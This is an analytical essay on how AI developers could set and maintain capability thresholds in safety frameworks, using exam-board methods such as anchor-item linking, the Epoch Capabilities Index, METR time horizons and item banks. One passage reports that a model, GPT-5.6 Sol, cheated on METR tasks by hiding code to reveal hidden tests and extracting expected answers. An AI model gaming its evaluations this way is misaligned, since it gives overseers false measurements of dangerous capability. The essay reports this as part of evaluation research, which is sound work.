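*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined every company's best practices would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because the thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

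These percentages measure how closely the documents match an ideal, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. They scored whether a commitment was present without assessing its quality, so a developer could gain points by publishing a badly chosen pass mark. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

Stein-Perlman looked instead at the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025, without using a scoring scheme. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the model was close to the High threshold but did not explain what result would have put it over. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice biology tests with no human comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests but mostly did not say what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

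A developer would need to fix how it runs and scores the test as well as publish a pass mark. Stein-Perlman notes that Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. The same model would have been below a pass mark of 0.5 under the first scoring rule and above it under the second.

Developers have a reasonable case for not fixing marks years ahead. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers, or may trigger well before a model is dangerous. A fixed public mark would also give a developer a target to stay just below, for instance by testing with weaker tools. Anthropic's current policy instead requires a strong overall argument that risks are low, so the company can use the best evidence available at the time. The company concedes that developers may differ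 widely on what makes a good argument.

A developer can still set the mark shortly before it tests each model. It could record the mark, the reasons for it, how harmful it assumed each kind of error would be, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and what it will do if the model reaches the mark, then publish the record with the results. The mark would have to last for only one round of testing, so rapid changes in the tests would matter much less. Zieky and Perie similarly advise exam boards to choose even the smoothing method before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse a board of picking the method that gave the answer it wanted.

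## Carrying a pass mark from an old test to a new one

A developer that replaces its test every round has to show that each new pass mark is as strict as the last, because a score of 60 on the new test may take more or less ability than 60 on the old one. Exam boards face the same problem whenever they write a new exam. They solve it by linking, a statistical adjustment that puts scores from different tests on one scale. The usual way to link two tests is to keep some of the old items, called anchor items, in the new one.

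### Anchor items

In an IRT model, the chance of solving an item depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the same item can have a different difficulty after a new calibration. The mean-sigma method finds the straight line that converts one scale to the other, using the average and spread (standard deviation) of the anchors' difficulties on each scale.

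Here are five anchors from the hypothetical virology test:

| Anchor item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Spread | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The slope of the line is the ratio of the spreads, 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. The line also has to pass through both averages, so its constant is 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.04:

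old = 0.8 × new + 1.04

If the old pass mark stood for an ability of 2.0, the new one is (2.0 − 1.04) / 0.8 = 1.2. As a check, both the old mark (1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0) and the new mark (0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2) are one spread above the anchors' average.

The developer then has to turn 1.2 back into a score. Suppose the new test has 100 fresh items, all with a difficulty of 2.2 and a discrimination of 1. A model at 1.2 has a 27% chance of answering each item correctly, so the pass mark of 60 on the old test becomes 27 on the new one. If the developer kept the mark at 60, it would raise the threshold from 2.0 to 3.1 on the old scale, even though the wording of its policy stayed the same.

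Anchors have been in use longer than the other items, so they have had the most time to leak. If leaks make all five look 0.5 easier on the new scale, their average drops to −0.3 and the pass mark drops from 1.2 to 0.7, which is a score of 18 instead of 27 on the fresh items. The developer would then wrongly count a model with an ability of 1.0 as having crossed the threshold, and would add safeguards too early.

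A single bad anchor can distort the mark even more. If only item 5 leaks, and its difficulty seems to fall from 1.7 to −0.8, the average is again −0.3, but the spread also shrinks and the mark drops to 0.4. This is easy to spot because the other four anchors still lie on one line, and dropping item 5 restores the mark of 1.2. But if all the anchors become easier by the same amount, they still lie on a line, so their difficulties don't reveal the problem.

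Linking also preserves any mistake in the old mark. If 60 was too high, 27 will be too. The method depends on both tests measuring the same ability, which would be doubtful if the old items were about published facts and the new ones about photographs of cell cultures.

### The 1986 reading scores

An item can become harder or easier even if nobody leaks it. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils and has tracked their reading since 1971. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how the 1986 results suggested a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Officials did not believe the fall was real and held back the results for more than five months.

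The Education Department appointed 15 experts to investigate. Most of them concluded that the pupils had not become worse readers, according to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had to answer more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high, because tougher graduation rules may have led weaker students to drop out. One member, the reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and attributed it to changes in teaching, such as the shift away from phonics. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

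NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out why reading scores had dropped in 1986. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded that reading ability had declined slightly by 1986 and then recovered, but that the larger drop in scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They still did not fully understand the results. Their advice, as Rothman (1990) reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also wanted NAEP to wait until new items had appeared in two consecutive assessments before using them to measure long-range trends.

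NAEP went on to run a long-term trend test separately from its main test. The two use different scales, and the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy, notes that their trends do not quite match in the years both cover.

For an AI model, the context of a question includes its instructions, the software around the model and the number of attempts. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that these details shift models' results systematically, while the usual statistical models treat the variation as random. If a new set-up makes the anchors look 0.5 harder, the mean-sigma calculation gives a pass mark of 1.7 instead of 1.2. A model at 1.5 would then not get the safeguards it should have, which is a worse mistake than the one caused by leaks.

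A developer can check for this more easily than NAEP could, by running a stored copy of last year's model on the anchors under both the old and the new conditions. Because the model is the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the conditions, and the developer can correct for it. The developer could also follow the advice about new items by running them alongside the old test for a round before any decision depends on them.

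### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI benchmarks rarely share items, but many models have been tested on several benchmarks, so the models can link them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its staff helped to write.

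The index treats a whole benchmark much as IRT treats a single item. A model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope depends on how much the questions vary. If they are all about equally hard, scores shoot up as models reach that level, and if they range from easy to very hard, scores climb slowly.

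Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is an earlier version of the pattern puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
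| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The distance in the last row is 2 × ln(4) / α, which follows from the formula. ARC-AGI separates two models near 145 better than WeirdML does, provided the two benchmarks are equally noisy, but it saturates much sooner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. Under the formula, a model at 174 would score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML.

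Overlapping benchmarks let the scale continue after one saturates. In late-2025 data from Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K's maths word problems but only 1% of a mock version of AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-5 solved 87% of the mock AIME and 25% of FrontierMath, a much harder test. These overlaps allow a comparison between GPT-5 and Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023 that scored 54% on GSM8K and has no result on the other two. Mistral 7B's index is 112 and GPT-5's is 150.

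GPT-4 would be a poor link by itself, since it scored near the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other. Other benchmarks among the 41 in the index can fill such gaps, but the data are still patchy. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

### Fitting the index

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes how Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026. The old method found the single set of values that best matched the scores. The new Bayesian method starts with a range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the scores to identify which combinations are plausible. Epoch reports the average of the plausible values as a model's ECI, with a 90% interval.

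The starting assumptions are loose. On the raw scale, before conversion to ECI points, every capability and difficulty from −50 to 50 is equally likely. The fit learns from the data how much slopes and noise vary between benchmarks. Actual scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. If σ is 5 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to about 2 points at an expected score of 95%.

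The scatter follows a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI implies an ECI of 178, while 99% implies 167. Results from other benchmarks reduce the effect in the full fit, but a perfect score sets no upper limit on ability, so the estimate still depends partly on the value that replaces it.

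In any IRT model, someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses the straight line through those two points to convert everything else. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

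### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic adapted the index for its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of that work, notes that the method can estimate a model's position from any subset of the benchmarks and show which benchmarks are below that model's level. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

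Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones. This could distort the scale. For example, if only four models had taken both kinds of test, all four might happen to be unusually good at the internal tasks and perform there like models 3 points higher. The fit would then treat the internal benchmarks as easier than they are, setting their difficulty 3 points too low. An ordinary model tested only on those benchmarks would get an index 3 points too low. If hundreds of models had taken both kinds of test, such quirks would be more likely to cancel out.

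*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) found that a large pool of benchmarks predicted models' rankings on unseen benchmarks better than a selection of ten. But similar benchmarks gain influence as their number grows. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking if every benchmark had equal weight, and 0.63 places if similar benchmarks shared their weight. An index built from fifty coding tests and two biology tests will probably measure mostly coding unless its developer corrects for this.

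Anthropic can still use its version to compare its own models. It would be a poor basis for a public promise, because outsiders could not recalculate the scores.

### A threshold of 165

A developer could use a general scale to write a threshold such as "stronger safeguards at an ECI of 165". The number would not depend on any one test, and new benchmarks could replace saturated ones as long as enough models had scores on both.

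One objection is that the units are arbitrary. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions. This is a bigger problem for measuring trends than for setting a threshold, which only has to be a point on the scale, whatever the units. But the units do matter for a safety buffer, which is a distance between two scores. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Nobody has shown that 5 points provides the same margin of safety at 165 as at 145, or any particular margin for biological weapons.

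The scale can also change. Epoch warns that a new fit may slightly change a model's index even if the model's own results stay the same, and that it may revisit the two reference points. A model at 164.8 could therefore cross the threshold, or one at 165.2 could drop back below it. A developer could prevent this by naming a fixed version of the index and linking later versions to it.

Setting a threshold is harder at the top of the scale, where one for new models would be. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely one benchmark, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, can place a model. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The second margin is probably too wide, because the calculation assumes equal noise at every score and real scores vary less near the ceiling. Precision still falls, however, and a threshold of 175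 would be of little use if the main evidence could not distinguish 172 from 180.

Newer benchmarks are not yet saturated, but their difficulty is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it, because few models have done well on these benchmarks yet. The first models to succeed may get an index that is too high at first and falls as more results come in.

Faulty items cause an error in the opposite direction. If wrong answer keys limit every model to 95% on ARC-AGI, the formula converts that score to an ECI of about 159, even for a far stronger model.

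Epoch says the index has no maximum, but it includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would be left out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises the same concern about safety frameworks, which justify releases partly by putting upper bounds on risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

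### Specialists

A single overall index can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. Suppose a model's index is based on 40 equally informative benchmarks, one of which covers virology. If a developer trains the model to do as well on virology as a general model whose index is 20 points higher, and nothing else changes, its index rises by only about half a point. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 is about 3 points wide.

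Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low index. In its data, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, a tiny coding model with an index of 85, solved 35% of GSM8K's maths problems, slightly more than Yi 6B, which has an index of 103. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse.

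The obvious fix is a separate index for each danger. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* covers mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build the cyber version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* used a cyber index built from about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

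These domain indexes reveal sudden jumps like that one well, but they would make poor fixed thresholds because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If every developer's models improved twice as fast at hacking as at everything else, the cyber index would not show it. The index is partly norm-referenced, since it describes a model's hacking ability by comparison with that of other models at the same general level.

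Another extension of the index, from late summer 2026, scores models and groups of people on the same four abilities. It uses more than one because most people find visual puzzles easy and hard science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single ranking can reproduce both. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks done by agents, and performance on older question-answering tests. Frontier models scored above every human group on science, but human experts were still ahead on the puzzles.

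The four-axis version predicted missing scores better than a single number did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, so it needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Without these assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. Even with them, four out of ten runs put the human groups in somewhat different places. A developer would have trouble defending a pass mark on an axis that might change on the next run.

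None of the four axes corresponds to helping someone make a weapon. The statistical model also adds the abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another, which is wrong for that purpose. For example, one AI model might have an ability of 3 in each of two skills, and another might have 6 in the first and 0 in the second. Both would have the same predicted score on a benchmark that weights the skills equally. But on a task with two steps of average difficulty, one for each skill, the first model has about a 95% chance of passing each step and completes the task about 91% of the time. The second almost never fails the first step but has an even chance at the second, so it completes the task about half the time. A version of the index that required every skill at once did not produce a stable fit.

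Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing, called cognitive diagnostic models, that may work better for weapons capabilities. Experts first list the skills each item requires, and the results show which of those skills the test taker has mastered. In one variant, a test taker who has all the required skills solves the item unless they slip, and one who is missing even one skill can solve it only by a lucky guess or a shortcut. A developer could then report that an AI model has mastered four of the five skills needed to coach a novice, and monitor the fifth. Experts would have to list the right skills, and an AI model that could coach a novice without the missing skill would look safer than it was.

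### A scale in bits

IRT cannot estimate how hard an item is until someone solves it. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposed a way around this in October 2026, which is to calculate the difficulty from the item itself. The items are sequences that a model has to continue, such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The solver has to find the rule, in this case Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. An item's difficulty in bits is the lowest value, over all the rules that work, of

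−log₂(probability of the rule) + log₂(steps needed to apply it)

Both quantities come from a fixed language model. The first is the probability it assigns to the rule's wording given the sequence, and the second is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes to apply the rule. The total is the sum of the two in bits, and each extra bit doubles the expected search. A rule with a probability of one in a million contributes about 20 bits, and processing 1,024 tokens to apply it adds 10, for a total of about 30.

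An examiner can generate a sequence from a complicated rule, so the test can include items that no current model can solve. Small open models are enough to check the answers. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of items to twelve language models and found a correlation of −0.79 between an item's difficulty in bits and how well the models did on it.

A pass mark in bits would not need anchor items, because a 150-bit item stays at 150 bits as long as evaluators keep the same reference model. But the figure is an upper bound, since an item is easier than its bit figure implies if the examiner has missed a simpler rule.

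The larger problem is that continuing sequences is very different from virology, and nobody knows how many bits of ability a model needs to coach a novice. The models' abilities in bits had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on ECI, a general capability index, but with at most twelve models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Even a perfect correlation with ECI would not help identify a model that is much stronger in one field than its general ability suggests.

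### From a number back to tasks

Supporters of a general scale can answer some of these objections by translating its numbers into tasks. Epoch publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any value of the index, so a threshold of 165 can become a list of what a typical model at 165 can do. Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

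Here C is capability on their original scale. GPT-5's score of 2.65 corresponds to tasks that take people about three hours. Their combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. A good index can therefore be a better guide to what models can do than most single tests.

The translation is less reliable for any one test. In Epoch's late-2025 data, twelve models or settings with an index between 139 and 141 scored from 53% to 78% on the mock AIME. If the mock AIME were a test of dangerous knowledge with a pass mark of 65%, three of the twelve would have been below the mark and nine above it, although their indexes are nearly equal.

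A translation into virology would also need virology data. A developer could add a test such as VCT to the index, collect scores from enough models to fit a curve, and find the index level at which models usually reach the pass mark. It could then start expensive tests such as uplift trials well before its models reached that level. The threshold itself should still be defined by the tasks, so that a model that passes the virology test still requires safeguards even if its general index is low.

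## Replacing test items that are solved or leaked

A common scale is useful only while someone keeps supplying new items for it. Exam boards need new items too, because candidates talk about the questions afterwards. They assemble each test from an item bank, a store of items of known difficulty.

### How an exam board runs its bank

A subject expert writes each item, and other experts check that the answer key is right and that the question has only one reasonable meaning. The board then tries the item out on real candidates without scoring it. It doesn't tell them which items are unscored, so they try equally hard on all of them. The board uses their answers to estimate how difficult the item is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, a step psychometricians call calibration.

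Exam boards limit how many candidates see each item. This matters most when a computer picks items to suit each candidate, because without a limit it would keep picking the same few excellent ones. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerised GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and they memorised many of its questions. Boards also periodically recalculate each item's difficulty. If one item has become much easier while the others have not, it has probably leaked, and the board retires it.

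AI evaluators can write and review test items in almost the same way as developers of tests for people. Truong and colleagues had a language model review suspicious questions first, so experts only had to check its reasoning. Trying out new items is easier with models than with people, because an evaluator can give an item to dozens of stored models in a day.

Unlike a person, a model run on the evaluator's own computers remembers nothing from a test afterward, because its weights stay the same. Items leak through people or through servers that keep records. To measure an item's exposure, an evaluator should therefore count the companies whose servers have received it, not the models that have answered it.

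### Too few test takers

Calibration carries over less well. Exam boards often have thousands of candidates, whereas the August 2026 study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the largest of its kind on safety benchmarks, had 192 models. Of these, 36 came from one developer, Alibaba. Related models share training data and methods, so they tend to fail the same items. If n models come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of r, they are worth roughly this many unrelated models:

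n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 192 models in families of 12 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 30.

Related models also make it harder to detect leaks. If models of a certain ability should solve an item 27% of the time, but eight out of ten unrelated models of that ability solve it, the item has almost certainly become easier, since this would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. If the ten are versions of one base model, their eight successes may be little more evidence than a single success, which has a 27% chance of happening even if the item hasn't become easier.

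Evaluators can't measure the difficulty of an item that no model has solved, but they can set a lower bound on it. If the strongest model fails an item 20 times in a row, its success rate on that item is at most 13.9%, at 95% confidence. For an item with a discrimination of 1, this means the difficulty is at least 1.8 units above the model's ability. But evaluators can't tell from the failures whether it is 2 units above or 20. This makes it hard to set a threshold, because the most useful items are those that today's models fail and a dangerous model would solve.

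Small samples also make the best items look better than they are. When an item happens to divide the models perfectly, with all the stronger ones solving it and all the weaker ones failing, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and calibrated the items separately on each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept, on average, only 28% of it in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

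Regularisation, which here means building in a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely, reduced the problem. The items then kept 68% and 76% of their estimated discrimination. The loss matters because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. Ten well-matched items with a discrimination of 2 give a standard error of 0.32. If their true discrimination is 28% of that, the standard error is 1.13, and a safety buffer based on 0.32 would be far too small.

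### Choosing items one at a time

An adaptive test needs fewer items than a fixed test. It starts with a rough estimate of the test taker's ability and gives the item that is most informative at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and chooses the next item.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated items on three quarters of their models and tried adaptive testing on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full score on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, with 18–34% less error than ten random items. This reduced the amount of testing by 97–99%. The advantage over random selection shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

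These tests measured safe behaviour, not dangerous capability. A model can do well on HarmBench by refusing everything, whether or not it could have helped. Someone would have to repeat the study on virology or hacking tasks before a developer relied on ten items to measure those capabilities. The models in the trial also came from the same group as those used for calibration. A new frontier model may be stronger than any in that group, leaving too few hard items to measure it.

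When testing for dangerous capabilities, exposing fewer items may matter more than saving money. An adaptive test that gives each model only ten items from a bank of 300 exposes about 3% of the bank at a time. But frontier models have similar abilities, so most of them would get the same ten. The evaluator could instead draw at random from the 30 most informative items, which would make the test slightly less precise but each leak less damaging.

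### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR avoids the problem of unsolved items by measuring how long tasks take people. Its time-horizon suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

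METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a task takes people, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A 40-hour task therefore has a place on the scale before any model has solved it.

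This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is fairly encouraging for thresholds set at several hours or more, at least up to the length of the longest tasks tested.

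The time people need for a task predicts a model's success less reliably on a single task than across many. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. A stable doubling time doesn't solve this for a developer whose pass mark is in hours, because the developer needs the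 horizon itself to be right.

Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For matching models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because these horizons were extrapolated, the mismatch doesn't come only from METR's tasks. If tidy tasks do make models look more capable than they are, a long horizon is weak evidence that a model has a capability, though a short one is still good evidence that it doesn't.

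Biology tasks are harder to measure by how long people take. An expert may need two hours to fix a failed experiment that a novice could never fix, so there is no novice time to record. Evaluators also can't ethically time people making a weapon, so they would have to time harmless substitutes.

### METR's revisions

In January, METR (2026) revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15, and changing the definition or estimated human completion time of 53 others. This increased the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that models could exploit. About 100 of the old tasks stayed the same, enough to link the two versions.

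METR's revision of its tasks changed the apparent rate of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. AI evaluators could write down the mix they want before choosing items, as an exam board would.

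The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to METR (2026), none of the tasks took over 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the revised suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

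A nearly saturated test suite can give only a rough estimate of a model's capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally, but still concluded that AI was improving faster than expected.

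Short tasks can do little to narrow that interval, because Opus 4.6 already solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. They can also distort the result, because METR's curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Cheating is another source of error. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. This is a reason to have people try to break a task's scoring before the task is added to the bank.

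In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new results from METR's tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

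### How long a new suite lasts

Before building a test suite, an evaluator can estimate how long it will stay useful. A suite whose tasks take people 1 to 32 hours covers five doublings in task length. If models' time horizon (the length of task they complete about half the time) starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months, it reaches 32 hours after 20 months. By then models solve about half of the longest tasks, and the suite has no harder tasks to set an upper limit on their ability.

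| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to go from 1 to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 35 months |
| 4 months | Round figure used here | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 18 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 revision | 15 months |

These lifetimes are overestimates, because measurements become imprecise before models reach the longest tasks, and part of the lifetime passes while the evaluator is still writing and checking the tasks. Frontier models are already at about 40 hours, so a suite whose longest tasks take 32 hours would be out of date from the start. For a suite to last 20 months from now, an evaluator would need tasks that take people up to 1,280 hours.

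The cost of timing people rises just as fast. If an evaluator had three people complete each of ten tasks at every doubling and paid them $100 an hour, the five doublings from 1 to 32 hours would take 1,860 hours of work and cost $186,000. The five from 40 to 1,280 hours would take 74,400 hours and cost about $7.4 million. A large developer could afford that, but the longest tasks would keep each person busy for 32 working weeks, during which models' horizons would nearly quadruple.

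Evaluators will therefore have to estimate how long most very long tasks take people. They could ask several experts for independent estimates and check the experts' accuracy on tasks that people have finished. They could also time people on parts of a task, although METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, are still one-hour tasks.

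### Generated tasks

A program can generate new test items from a template. For a hacking test, it might build a small network with randomly chosen software and passwords and a hidden flaw, then check whether the model has reached a protected file. If one network leaks, the evaluator generates another. Calibrating the template once could be enough if the versions are equally hard, but some random choices will make a network much easier, so evaluators should check the difficulty of a sample. Models may also learn the template, and then their scores even on new versions will overstate their skill at hacking real networks.

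Existing software is another large source of tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, models have to rebuild existing programs. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 essay that argues for longer tasks, cites Epoch's report that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch believes the same work would take a human engineer weeks.

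METR estimated 12 hours for the same model. One success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, but the kind of task probably matters too. When a model rebuilds an existing program, it has a complete example of what the result should do. A threshold in hours should therefore specify the kind of task. Otherwise, a developer could change whether its model reaches the threshold by choosing different tasks.

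AI models might eventually write replacement tests, but for now they solve good tests faster than they can help replace them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Tasks with no maximum score

Evaluators need fewer new items for tests with no fixed maximum score, such as Anthropic's test of speeding up language-model training. These tests keep distinguishing more capable models from less capable ones until the code approaches the limits of the hardware.

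This makes models comparable, but the developer still has to choose a pass mark. A model that achieves eight times an expert's speed-up may still be unable to replace the expert, who also decides what is worth speeding up. Scores may also jump when a model finds a single trick, so evaluators need several such tasks.

People have to grade other open-ended work. METR's evaluation-design task is one example. Another task asks models to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people on it. Such tasks test judgment, which automatic scoring mostly misses, but experts have to spend time grading every model, and two experts may disagree about the same answer.

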